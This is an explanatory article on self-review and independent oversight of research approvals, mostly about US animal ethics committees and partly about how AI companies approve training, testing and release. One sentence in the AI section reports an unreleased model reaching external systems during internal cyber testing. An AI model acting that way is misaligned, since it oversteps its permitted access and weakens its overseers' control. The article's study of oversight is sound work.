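# Self-review and independent oversight of research approvals, from animal experiments to AI development

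## How experiments get approved, and what self-review means

Research approval is the decision to let an experiment go ahead when it could harm people, animals or the wider public. In biomedical research a committee usually decides, with separate kinds of committee for experiments on animals and research on human subjects. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make comparable decisions about training, testing and releasing their models. In many of these settings the reviewers work for the university or company that wants to do the work. They know the work well, but their employer has something to gain from it. One worry is that such reviewers look closely at how an experiment will run but take for granted that it should happen.

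### One animal experiment, from idea to inspection

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants to infect mice with a virus to test a new drug. She needs a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, describes the steps in its guidance for applicants. While she is still planning, it advises her to consult the university's veterinarian and senior members of its animal committee, and to search the literature for ways to avoid using animals. Nobody has to approve anything at this stage.

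The researcher's grant application must describe the procedures, explain why she needs live mice rather than, for example, a computer model, and say how she will limit pain. A panel of outside scientists then scores the application, mainly on scientific merit. A poor answer about the animals can lower the score or block the award until she fixes the problem.

The university's own Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), which US law requires each research institution to have, must rule on a project only once its score is good enough to attract funding. The committee can approve the project, demand changes or withhold approval, and NIAID cannot release the grant without its approval. NIAID warns applicants that a project can go through the whole of the first peer review before the IACUC sees it. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025),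 a review of twelve empirical studies, concludes that funding already won can make a committee more likely to approve a project, although that finding rests on one American interview study with 45 past and present committee members.

Once the money arrives, the researcher runs the experiment and is responsible for it. NIAID describes the approved plan, or protocol, as a contract between her and the IACUC. She needs new approval before she changes the species, the aims of the study or the anaesthetic, or does anything that would cause the mice more pain. The committee inspects the animal facilities every six months, reviews the whole project again at least every three years, and can suspend it. The NIH Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) oversees the committee. Before any award, OLAW must accept a written commitment from the university, called an assurance. The committee reports to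 OLAW every year through a university official. OLAW can withdraw the assurance, which would end the university's access to NIH money for animal research, but NIAID calls that extremely rare.

### Four approvals in an AI company

An AI company usually pays for its own research, so no panel of outside scientists scores a project before it gets funding. The company itself gives most of the approvals.

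An AI developer first decides whether to start a large training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. According to the company statement in *OpenAI*, a note from the technology-analyst firm Constellation Research, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back its largest planned run in August 2026 while it used smaller runs to check how the model behaved. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release.

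The company also decides whether and how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three leading developers all planned such tests, typically during training and before and after release. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, so the test is itself an experiment that carries risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

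Internal use begins when a company's own staff start working with a model that the public does not have. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its model Astra, to be done before wider use inside the company. The evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Formal review of internal use is still partial. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, and it extends to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is a model that gets around human oversight.

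Public release is the approval with the clearest division of roles. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model's dangerous abilities reach a level that OpenAI calls High, the company may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026, according to eWeek.

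### Purpose and method

Any of these reviewers could ask whether an experiment is worth doing, given its harms or risks, which is the question of purpose. They could also ask how to do it with less harm or risk, which is the question of method. For the mouse study, the question of purpose is whether the drug is promising enough, and the disease serious enough, to justify making animals ill. The question of method is which painkiller to use, how many mice to infect, and how sick a mouse may become before staff kill it painlessly.

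Suppose an AI company wants to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. How to seal off the test machines, who should watch the model and when to stop are questions of method. Whether to build a model with such skills, and whether any test result would change what the company does next, are questions of purpose. The changes that eWeek described after OpenAI's cyber test (tighter isolation, network access and permissions) all concern method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. This proposal also largely concerns method, since a company could make a sound safety case for a system that nobody had good reason to build.

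The American rules for animal research focus committees mainly on how an experiment is done. OLAW's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) lists seven requirements that a project must meet. They concern pain, anaesthesia, the killing of animals in severe distress, housing, veterinary care, staff training and the manner of killing. A separate set of government principles covers purpose. Under one of them, researchers should give "due consideration" to an experiment's relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society. In its answers to committees' questions, OLAW has explained that the grant panel concentrates on scientific merit and the IACUC on animal welfare, with some unavoidable overlap. Universities write this division into their own rules. Under UC Merced's *Assessing Scientific Merit* (2018), the committee judges a project's rationale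 and design only as far as needed to justify using live animals.

The grant panel judges whether the science is good, and the committee judges whether the animals will suffer more than the science requires. A project can pass both tests even if its result is worth less than the suffering, because neither group is clearly responsible for comparing the two. Funders can partly close this gap by requiring applicants to justify animal use earlier. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine is an advocacy group that favours human-based research methods. Its statement *Physicians Committee Applauds New Guidance on Animal Use From Two NIH Institutes* describes new guidance from the NIH's cancer institute and its heart, lung and blood institute, under which applicants who use animals must justify the choice in the part of the application that the public can read.

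The standard guide to method is the three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using something other than animals, such as cells in a dish or a computer model. Reduction means using the fewest animals that will still give a valid result. Refinement means hurting the animals less, for example through better pain relief. Russell and Burch put them in that order of priority. Reduction and refinement can conflict, because sometimes the only way to spare each animal some distress is to spread the procedures over more animals. OLAW treats the US government principles as equivalent to the three Rs and expects committees to consider them. But as Milford and colleagues point out, the three Rs give no guidance on which experiments should take place. Even replacement means finding another way to reach the researcher's aim, without questioning the aim itself.

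Reviewers usually use harm-benefit analysis to judge whether an experiment's purpose justifies it. They estimate the harm that the experiment will still cause after its designers have reduced it as far as they can, estimate the expected benefit, and approve the experiment only if the benefit justifies the harm. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia add a limit on harm that no experiment may exceed. Harm and benefit are hard to compare because animal pain and medical knowledge have no common unit, and because the benefit depends on sound design. A badly designed study produces no benefit to justify the suffering, so some researchers want reviewers to check the design first. European Union law requires a state-designated authority to assess the three Rs, the design, and the balance of harm and benefit. The US Animal Welfare Act requires review by an IACUC, but the committee does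 not have to evaluate the science except where it affects animal welfare. Milford and colleagues note that even the European directive has a detailed scheme for grading harms but none for grading benefits, beyond a list of permitted purposes.

### Self-review and conflicts of interest

Self-review is the approval or assessment of work by people who did it, manage it, or belong to the organisation that gains from it. A conflict of interest is an individual reviewer's financial, career or personal stake that could sway their judgement. The common remedy is recusal, in which the conflicted member withdraws from the discussion, the vote or both. Under OLAW's Policy, a committee member who is personally involved in a project may answer the committee's questions about it, but may not otherwise take part in the review or count towards the minimum attendance for a vote.

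Recusal does not end self-review. If the mouse researcher sits on her university's committee, she must step aside when her own project comes up, but most of the remaining members are likely to be her colleagues. Their university stands to receive the grant, and some of them may need the committee's approval for their own experiments later.

There are still arguments for using insiders. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, compared internal and external boards for AI companies. They argued that internal members get information more easily and understand how the organisation works, but that management can disband an internal board, and that its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice and find it harder to speak openly about risks when doing so threatens profits. Whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks probably depends on the task.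 Inside knowledge may be nearly all that matters when choosing a better anaesthetic, but it helps little when a reviewer has to tell a powerful colleague that his project should not happen.

### Five kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent in five separate ways, depending on who appoints them, who pays them, who reviews alongside them, what they may see, and what they can stop. People often call a reviewer "independent" without saying which of these they mean.

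Whoever appoints reviewers can choose agreeable ones, so Schuett and colleagues consider a board more independent if it selects its own later members. Whoever pays reviewers has leverage over them, which an organisation can weaken by committing the money years in advance through a separate trust. One outsider among the applicant's colleagues has a harder time objecting than a group of outsiders would. An external board depends on public information and on whatever the company hands over, and the company can delay that material or bury the important part in a long document. Reviewers may have the power to block a project or only to advise on it.

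Three bodies have quite different mixtures of these: the IACUC; the ethics board that Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, ran until 2022; and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram.

| | IACUC | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The institution's chief executive | The company's board of directors, for the first members | A special formation committee at first, then a committee of the board itself |
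| Who pays them | Mostly the institution, as their employer | The company, by the year and by the meeting | A trust that Meta funds several years ahead |
| Who sits with them | Mostly colleagues of the applicant, with at least one outsider | Other outsiders | Other outsiders |
| What they may see | Every project description, and all animal facilities twice a year | What the company shares, and public information | What the company shares, and public information |
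| What they can stop | Any animal experiment at the institution | Nothing | Particular decisions about posts |

Axon's board shows that outside membership achieves little by itself. Its eleven members came from outside the company, which paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. The board had no power to stop the plan, and nine members resigned. Meta's board can overrule the company, but only on individual posts, not on what it builds. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI ethics board that could overrule its company.

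The IACUC is nearly the opposite of Axon's board. OLAW's Policy calls it "an agent of the institution", the chief executive picks its members, and most of them are paid by the institution they review. Yet it can refuse a project, and no university official may then approve it. It can also halt an ongoing experiment by a majority vote at a meeting that most of its members attend. Refusing a project takes more effort than approving one, however. If no member asks for a full meeting, the chair can give a proposal to a single reviewer, who may approve it, ask for changes or send it to the whole committee, but may not reject it.

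## US animal research committees: the same proposals reviewed twice

An IACUC can refuse any animal experiment at its institution but rarely does. To find out why, researchers have counted who sits on the committees and sent proposals already judged by one committee to another for review.

### Who sits on an IACUC

Federal rules set only a minimum membership. OLAW's Policy, which covers institutions that receive NIH money, requires at least five members, including a veterinarian responsible for the institution's animals, a scientist experienced in animal research, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, such as a lawyer or member of the clergy, and someone with no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. The Animal Welfare Act requires at least three members, including a chairperson, a veterinarian, and an outsider who represents the community's interest in the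 proper care of animals and does not use laboratory animals. One person can sometimes fill two roles, so a local lawyer may count as both the non-scientist and the outsider.

The institution's chief executive chooses all the committee's members, including the outsider. The committee reports to an Institutional Official, who has legal authority to commit the institution to following the Act, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Information Resources for Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees 1985-1999*.

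The rules guarantee each group a seat but put no limit on the number of animal researchers. One outsider makes up 20% of a committee of five but 4% of a committee of 23. Since IACUCs decide by majority vote, an outsider's vote carries less weight as the committee grows, unless the institution chooses to appoint more outsiders.

Large institutions have mostly not appointed many more outsiders or nonscientists than the required minimum. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, used freedom-of-information requests to get committee membership lists from the 25 institutions that received the most NIH money in 2010. They excluded four whose lists left out too many members' roles. Committees at the other 21 had 23 members on average. Animal researchers made up 67% of the members, veterinarians 15%, outsiders 10%, and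 staff who were not scientists 8%. Animal researchers also chaired 93% of the committees.

On a committee of 23, those shares come to about 15 animal researchers and two outsiders. The researchers could approve a project even if everyone else voted against it. The University of Pittsburgh had 30 animal researchers and two outsiders among its 37 members. The University of Alabama at Birmingham listed no outsider, although the rules require one. The 67% may be too low, because Hansen and colleagues counted veterinarians separately, and at five of the universities every veterinarian on the committee also took part in animal research.

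Hansen and colleagues think this mix makes committees more likely to approve proposals. Members usually meet face to face and vote openly, which makes it harder to oppose a colleague. Hansen and colleagues want more outsiders on the committees and point to Sweden, where lay people and animal welfare experts must fill half the seats, and Australia, where they must fill a third.

Goodman and Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against animal experiments, and the authors declared no conflict of interest. That is more a reason to be careful with the interpretation than with the counts, which come from lists the institutions filed with OLAW. The more important limitation is that the study did not test whether a committee's make-up changes its decisions, which the authors left to later researchers. It also covered only the institutions with the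 most grant money, and a small college with a committee of five may look different.

Many proposals may never reach a committee vote. According to *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, most US research institutions now allow a single reviewer to approve them. The chair chooses that reviewer, so the share of chairs who are animal researchers (93%) may matter more than the share of members who are (67%). The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine wants institutions to stop using single reviewers for new proposals and to keep them for annual reviews.

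### One proposal, two committees

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) compared two committees' decisions on the same proposals. A random sample of 50 IACUCs each supplied the last three animal behaviour proposals it had reviewed, and another committee in the sample then reviewed each of the 150 proposals again. The second committee could approve a proposal as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until the researcher supplied more information, or reject it. The plan also called for individual members to rate the proposals on points such as scientific merit. The grant abstract, reproduced in the funding database Grantome, gives the number of members as about 500.

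The two committees' verdicts were statistically unrelated. They differed on 118 of the 150 proposals (79%). Some of these differences may have been small, such as one committee approving a proposal outright and the other approving it with conditions.

If one committee approves 98% of proposals and another approves 60%, they will agree on about 60% of them even if both choose at random. Agreement is evidence of shared judgement only when it exceeds the level expected by chance, and in this study it did not. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* (2001), a note on the study in the journal *Animal Welfare*, reported the same result for mild and severe procedures.

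According to Hansen and colleagues, the committees had approved 98% of their own proposals, which would be about 147 of the 150. So when an outside committee rejected a proposal, the home committee had nearly always approved it. Plous and Herzog concluded that IACUCs "will rarely disapprove of protocols that other committees feel should be rejected". Home committees also rated the quality of their own proposals much higher than outside reviewers did.

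Reviewers found 61% of the proposals barely understandable, poorly designed, or unconvincing in their case for the type and number of animals. According to *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011), reviewers in the same study rated only 45% of the proposals good or excellent, could make little or no sense of about 35%, and thought 31% had little or no value. Rice is an anaesthesiologist with no ethical objection to animal research.

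Reviewers saw little or no value in 31% of the 150 proposals, or about 46. The home committees had turned down only about three proposals in all, so they must have approved more than 40 of these. The reviewers could have been wrong about some of them.

Plous and Herzog acknowledged that second reviews tended to be harsher than first ones, and that their method might explain part of the result. An outside committee can be harsher because its verdict delays nobody's work and it will never have to face the researcher. But Plous and Herzog did not think this explained everything, and they were probably right, because the two sets of verdicts also ranked the proposals differently. If outside committees had simply marked every proposal down by one grade, the order would have stayed the same.

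A more serious limitation is that the home committees approved nearly everything. Because their verdicts barely varied, the outside committees' verdicts could not correlate strongly with them. The four-way scale helps a little, because home committees could still distinguish between approving outright and approving with conditions. Even so, the study seems to be better evidence that home committees are comparatively lenient than that committees decide at random.

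The home committees may also have had good reasons for being more lenient. They could question the researcher, and their veterinarian knew the laboratory and its staff. An outside committee probably had little more than the paperwork, and reviewers could not follow about a third of it, so some of the harsh verdicts may have been reactions to bad writing. Plous and Herzog replied to comments on the study in *Science* later in 2001.

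The study also suggests that a committee's tie to its own institution matters more than the number of researchers on it. The outside committees were IACUCs too, so animal researchers presumably dominated them as well, yet these committees judged the same proposals more harshly. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the home committees knew more.

### Agreement on method, disagreement on justification

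Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, searched for studies of animal ethics committees up to 2012 and described only two that compared whole committees' decisions on the same proposals. These were Plous and Herzog's study and a 1989 study by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser. Dresser had 32 American committees review four invented proposals, all involving common procedures. The committees generally agreed that researchers should change the proposals to reduce pain and distress, but they agreed less on how to assess whether the use of animals was justified.

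Varga reports a similar pattern in Plous and Herzog's data. Individual reviewers disagreed significantly on every aspect of the proposals except the animals' expected pain, which was the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria.

Committees seem to be able to judge method consistently when they share a scale, and to have more trouble judging purpose, for which they have no shared scale. Plous and Herzog suggested better training for reviewers and a more standard review process. Both would probably make verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily better, because the shared standard could be too lenient.

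### What a 98% approval rate can show

A high approval rate alone does not show whether committees are doing their job, because it does not show how many proposals deserved to be rejected. Critics often treat a high rate as proof that committees are failing, while others reply that nobody has ever set a standard for how many proposals a committee should reject.

Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals and approves 98. A strict committee might have received two unjustified proposals and rejected both, so none of its approvals is wrong. A lax committee might have received 20 unjustified proposals and rejected two, so 18 of its 98 approvals, or about 18%, are wrong. A third committee might also have received 20 unjustified proposals but persuaded the researchers to fix 18 of them before it voted.

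| | Strict committee | Lax committee | Committee that corrects proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unjustified on arrival | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Put right before the vote | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approved | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Wrongly approved | 0 | 18 | 0 |

All three have an approval rate of 98%. The strict committee caught every unjustified proposal, and the lax committee missed nine out of ten.

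Even a 100% approval rate is compatible with careful review. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite figures in which the UK, France, Germany, Spain, Poland and Denmark, among others, rejected no applications. In the UK, a government department, the Home Office, approves applications, so review by a committee of the researcher's colleagues cannot fully explain high approval rates.

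Azilagbetor and colleagues, who are bioethicists, offer several innocent explanations. Researchers know the rules and have little reason to spend months on an application that will fail. In Switzerland they must do their own harm-benefit analysis before they apply. Funders have usually turned down the weakest projects already, and an institution's animal welfare staff often help with the planning. If a non-animal method would answer the question, the proposal may never reach the committee. Researchers can also redesign a rejected project and resubmit it, so some rejections turn into approvals.

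Committees mainly ask for changes. Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, but 18% of them only after modification, and most of the changes were refinements. Larry Carbone, a veterinarian who served on an IACUC for many years, wrote that the committees do not "function by rejecting animal protocols", especially when a funder such as the NIH has already reviewed the project favourably. Rice quotes him to show how easy approval is, but his remark could equally describe a committee that corrects proposals.

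These explanations are convincing for faults of method, because a committee can make a bad proposal acceptable by requiring a better anaesthetic or fewer mice. Such changes can't justify an experiment whose result nobody needs. The third committee in the table has a clean record only if revision could fix the faults in all 18 proposals it corrected. If some of those experiments were not worth doing, better pain relief would have made them less cruel, but they might still have been unjustified.

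Azilagbetor and colleagues worry about something similar, which they call "modify for approval". A committee keeps asking for changes until the expected harm falls below the expected benefit, and then approves. This is not obviously a mistake, because harm-benefit analysis allows an experiment if its harm really has fallen below its benefit, however that happened. The worry is stronger if the changes also reduce the benefit, for instance if a researcher cuts the number of animals so far that the result becomes unreliable. It is also stronger if the committee never examined the benefit closely, because it is then comparing a careful estimate of harm with the applicant's own claims.

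Some evidence suggests that committees approve proposals without enough information. Nordgren and Röcklinsberg examined Swedish applications from 2002 to use genetically modified animals and found that committees often approved them despite too little information on ethically relevant points. The reasons for using such animals were also often unclear. A committee could not have carried out a sound harm-benefit analysis on applications like those.

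Review boards for human research also approve nearly everything, as Azilagbetor and colleagues point out, but people, unlike animals, can decline to take part. A mistaken approval of an animal experiment therefore has one fewer chance of being caught. Azilagbetor and colleagues still oppose any target for rejections. A committee with a quota might reject sound projects in a good year, or stop looking for unsound ones in a bad year once it had met the quota.

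### Telling a strict committee from a lax one

A committee's approval rate does not measure how often it catches unjustified proposals. Estimating that requires comparing its decisions with independent judgements of the same proposals.

The most direct way to tell a strict committee from a lax one is blind second review, in which other reviewers judge a sample of the committee's proposals without knowing what it decided. Perfect reviewers would object to none of the strict committee's 98 approvals and to 18 of the lax committee's. Real reviewers make mistakes, and Plous and Herzog's result suggests that outsiders are too harsh at least some of the time. If they wrongly objected to one sound proposal in ten, they would raise about 10 objections against the strict committee and 26 against the lax one. That is still a clear difference if somebody knows how harsh the reviewers are, but with a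 single committee and an unknown error rate, 26 objections could mean either a lax committee or overly harsh reviewers.

One remedy would be for an institution to send a random share of its new proposals to another institution's committee and agree to accept its decisions. The outside reviewers would then face the consequences of a refusal, as the home committee does, and could question the researcher in the same way. This would make the two committees' rejection rates much easier to compare than they were in 2001.

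Planted test proposals can show whether a committee's decisions are right. An investigator writes proposals with known faults, mixes them with real ones and counts how many the committee catches. Of 20 faulty proposals, the strict committee should catch nearly all and the lax committee about two. Planting sound proposals in the same way would show how often reviewers object without good reason, which blind second review does not measure. Researchers have already sent test proposals to human-subject boards.

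Planting faults in proposals works best when everybody agrees what the fault is, such as surgery without pain relief. It is harder to plant a fault in an experiment's purpose, because reasonable people disagree about which experiments are worth doing. An investigator could still use extreme cases, such as severe and lasting pain in pursuit of a trivial result. A committee that asked for better housing and then approved such a project would have shown that it was not considering purpose.

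Assessing the work after it is done tests the forecasts the committee relied on. European Union law already requires part of this. Researchers must classify the expected severity of each procedure beforehand and afterwards report how much each animal actually suffered. If animals regularly suffer more than the application predicted, the committee has been relying on underestimates of harm. Varga argues for using animal suffering in this way to measure how well committees perform. Only a few of the 19 studies in her review looked at outcomes, and those mostly counted approvals or measured researchers' compliance with the committee's decisions.

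Benefits take longer to appear and are harder to measure. An assessor could at least check whether the researcher completed and published the study, and whether it answered its research question. A sensible experiment can fail, so one disappointing result is weak evidence about the committee that approved it. A long run of unpublished or unusable studies would be stronger evidence. Azilagbetor and colleagues suggest that committees learn from such retrospective reviews and publish their decisions, including rejections, with the reasons. They would delay publication and leave out names to protect researchers' ideas and safety.

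Reviewing experiments after they are done cannot identify good proposals that a committee wrongly refused, because those experiments were never carried out. Committees approve 98% of proposals, so there cannot be many such refusals.

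## What animal committees discuss and what they leave out

Approval rates don't show what committee members discuss before they vote, so researchers have interviewed and surveyed members, read committees' paperwork and, in one project, recorded the meetings.

Milford and colleagues reviewed twelve studies and found that committees discussed harms more often and in more detail than benefits, and seldom weighed one against the other. Members often assumed the benefits without analysing them. Of the three Rs, refinement got the most attention and replacement the least, the reverse of Russell and Burch's order of priority. When committees considered reduction, they mostly looked at the number of animals in the experiment and the statistics behind it, and paid little attention to other ways of using fewer animals, such as sharing tissue or data between laboratories.

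The evidence is thinner than the number of studies might suggest. Seven of the twelve relied on what members said about themselves, and five on documents or transcripts. Six of the twelve came from the United States, and four of those had the same first author, Jerald Silverman. Two of Silverman's studies analysed the same recordings of committee meetings, the only such recordings in the review. The ranking of the three Rs is based largely on those recordings, and the finding that members assume the benefits is based largely on a single set of interviews.

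### Eighty-seven recorded discussions

For *Decision Making and the IACUC* (2015), Silverman, Lidz and colleagues recorded one full committee meeting in 2011 at each of ten American research institutions, all among the 50 that received the most NIH money. They analysed the discussions of 87 proposals, 51 of them new and most of the others renewals or amendments. They chose only proposals that the institution itself expected to cause more than slight or momentary pain or distress, so the purpose of the research should have mattered a great deal.

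They then sorted the conversation by topic. Each time somebody spoke, they counted each topic that person raised once, however often the speaker returned to it. This produced 5,632 mentions. Pain and distress came first with 14.5%, followed by the experimental procedures, the design of the study, whether the researcher had filled in the form completely, and how and when the animals would die. Those five topics made up nearly 60% of all mentions. The importance of the research, including its scientific and social value, made up 0.8%, and members brought up the completeness of the form 13 times as often.

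| Topic | Mentions | Proposals in which anyone raised it (of 87) | Proposals with a focused discussion (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or distress | 816 | 75 | 40 |
| Skill and experience of the researchers | 358 | 39 | 9 |
| Number of animals | 297 | 47 | 22 |
| Choice of species | 171 | 55 | 3 |
| Importance of the research | 43 | 30 | Not given |
| Alternatives to animals or to painful procedures | 29 | 13 | 3 |

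For the last column, Silverman reread 72 of the discussions, leaving out the amendments and one very short exchange, and judged whether each topic had received at least minimally useful attention. He set a low bar, counting pain as addressed if the member presenting the proposal named the painkiller. Even so, of the 61 proposals that clearly involved substantial pain or distress, 21 received no focused discussion of how to deal with it. Silverman made these judgements alone, so they are less reliable than the counts.

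The importance of the research came up in about a third of the discussions, but usually only in passing (43 mentions across 30 proposals). When pain came up, it was mentioned about eleven times per discussion. None of the ten committees carried out a specific harm-benefit analysis. Nobody at any meeting asked whether an experiment repeated earlier work, although American rules require researchers to assure the committee that they are not duplicating experiments unnecessarily.

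The committees did discuss some science, as study design was their third most common topic. This is in some tension with Milford and colleagues' conclusion that committees often neglect scientific validity. But Silverman and colleagues had the impression that members discussed design and procedures mainly to protect the animals' wellbeing, which would make even these conversations largely about method.

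A topic that never came up in a meeting may still have been considered beforehand. Everyone present could read the full proposal, and Silverman and colleagues accept that the assigned reviewers may have found the written answers adequate, or that the committee may have settled a point in an earlier round. The ten well-funded institutions in 2011 may also differ from institutions in other places and years. On the other hand, the members had agreed to be recorded, so they had reason to be thorough. Full meetings are also probably where proposals get the most discussion, since a proposal that goes to a single reviewer may get none.

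### Who raised which topics

Only eight of the 137 voting members on the ten committees were community members. Milford and colleagues summarise a second analysis of the recordings, from 2017, that looked at who led the discussions. Scientists made most of the comments, but veterinarians and chairs made the most per person. Scientists were more likely than other members to discuss the choice of species, the number of animals and the research team's skills. One or two members, mostly researchers, introduced each proposal and influenced what the others discussed.

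Outsiders raised much the same topics as other committee members. *Tough decisions about protocol review* (2017), a letter whose authors included staff of OLAW and the US Department of Agriculture, compared the topics raised by scientists, veterinarians and outsiders. The five most common topics came in nearly the same order for all three groups, and the least common topics were also in a similar order. This is weak evidence against the idea that adding an outsider or two will get a committee to discuss the purpose of the research. The comparison included only eight outsiders across ten committees, so it cannot show what would happen if outsiders filled half the seats.

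The letter also reported unpublished figures from Silverman's group, in which other members were more likely to take up a topic if the presenter had mentioned it. The increase was greatest for the hardest topics, such as the benefit of the study and alternatives to animals. The letter interprets this as reluctance to be the first to raise a difficult subject. But presenters may have mentioned a study's value mainly when it was doubtful, in which case other members might have raised it anyway. If reluctance is the right explanation, a committee could get more discussion of purpose by requiring every presenter to say what the experiment is for and whether that justifies the harm.

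### What members report about themselves

Members' accounts of their committees are more favorable than the recordings. Silverman's group published two surveys of American committees in 2012, with 768 and 1,007 respondents. In one, as Varga notes, 98% said that their committee advanced animal welfare. Members also said that they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals. In an older study of three committees, 76% of respondents agreed that committees should discuss alternatives for every proposal, but at the recorded meetings somebody mentioned alternatives for 15% of the proposals. Milford and colleagues found that members claimed to check the number of animals, but transcripts and review forms showed that committees often overlooked it or dealt with it narrowly.

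These comparisons are loose, because the surveys and the recordings did not cover the same people, and members may have looked for alternatives outside meetings. But people tend to overstate how carefully they do their jobs, so the recordings are probably the better guide to what committees discuss.

The interviews and the recordings give similar evidence on how committees treat benefits. *Mission creep or mission lapse?* (Waltz, Fisher and Walker, 2023) draws on 45 interviews with members of IACUCs and IRBs (the committees that review research on human subjects) and with researchers who had experience of oversight. The interviewees generally trusted that research was necessary and valuable. They often assumed that a proposal had social value, or that earlier review had confirmed its rigour and merit, especially if that review had led to funding. Some said that judging the science was not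 part of their legal role. Others were uneasy about how the system evaluates the quality and value of research.

This is the most direct evidence that reviewers take the purpose of an experiment for granted. It is more credible than the survey answers because the interviewees were admitting to a gap in their own work. But interviews about general habits cannot show how often the assumption was wrong, or how many experiments a closer look would have stopped.

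Canadian members gave similar accounts, although Canadian policy requires committees to weigh harm to the animals against the expected benefit and to review more invasive procedures more closely. For *Decisions about the Use of Animals in Research*, Schuppli (2011) interviewed 28 members of four university committees in western Canada in 2001 and 2002. She also sat on one of the committees as a student representative for two and a half years and reviewed 587 proposals in that time. She found that members concentrated on reducing harm and gave less attention to whether the research was justified.

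Half of Schuppli's interviewees said they tried to use some form of harm-benefit assessment, but they meant different things by it. Seven wanted evidence that the benefits outweighed the harm, while two accepted any potential benefit to people, however much the animals suffered. Five thought justification mattered only in extreme cases. Five said benefits might be too hard to assess. One scientist called them "totally unpredictable" and said his committee therefore looked mostly at the harm to the animals. Seven members thought no benefit could justify suffering beyond a certain limit. One veterinarian, for example, would not approve a burn study.

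Milford and colleagues also report that some committee members said they had been told not to review social value and to concentrate on reducing harm. Their source, a 2019 paper by Ormandy, Weary and colleagues in *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, does not quite support this. Ormandy and colleagues reported on a two-day meeting in Vancouver in 2013, where eleven academics and policy specialists from seven countries compared how their countries govern animal research. They wrote that a committee may limit ethical review by giving members such an instruction, but they did not quote anyone who had received one or say how common this was. The experts generally agreed that reviewers should look beyond the technical details and the effects on the animals and make a broader value judgement.

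### Why members rarely question the purpose

The best-supported explanation is that each body in the chain assumes another has already judged the research's purpose. Waltz and colleagues call the result "mission lapse", because no organisation is clearly responsible for ensuring that the research could advance science and benefit society. Some of Schuppli's interviewees believed that scientific peer review had settled whether the research was ethically justified. Queen's University's *Protocol Review Flow Chart* (2015), which sets out the steps for a Canadian committee, lists the funding source and peer review for merit as the second step, before alternatives to animals.

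Members also defer to the applicant's expertise. Milford and colleagues report that members in the interview study looked less closely at the quality of research when they trusted the applicant. Respondents to one of the 2012 surveys said that applicants' credentials made no difference to the quality of review. Both findings are self-reports, and people may not notice when they are deferring. The recordings don't show whether members were deferring, but members discussed the research team's skills in depth for only nine of 72 proposals, and in an earlier survey 89% of respondents thought that the animal users at their institution were skilled enough. Some members in another study felt unqualified to judge even the number of animals when a proposal was outside their field. They would presumably find it harder still to judge how much such a study might contribute to medicine.

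Reluctance to criticise colleagues probably plays a part as well. Hansen and colleagues found that two-thirds of the members at large American institutions were animal researchers, who may later review one another's proposals. Schuppli and Fraser (2007), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of research ethics committees*, used the same 28 Canadian interviews to study how the committees worked as groups, and found a bias towards the interests of the institution and of research. According to Ormandy and colleagues, Schuppli and Fraser attributed this bias to the dominance of scientists, chairs who did not encourage community and minority members to speak, "community" members who had ties to the university, and members pursuing personal agendas. Heavy workloads and poor participation also weakened review. Some respondents to the 2012 surveys had joined their committees partly to prevent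 anyone from obstructing their own research.

Outsiders who have no obligations to the institution may still share its outlook. In most of the countries represented at the Vancouver meeting, committees sometimes found new community members among the acquaintances of existing ones. One community member told Schuppli, "Obviously I completely believe in animal research or I wouldn't be on the committee."

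Reluctance is only part of the reason committees criticise method so freely. They can also check the answer to a question about method, such as which painkiller to use. The 2017 letter suggests that this is why statistics, anaesthesia and monitoring dominate the discussion, while members leave aside the value of the study, which is more subjective.

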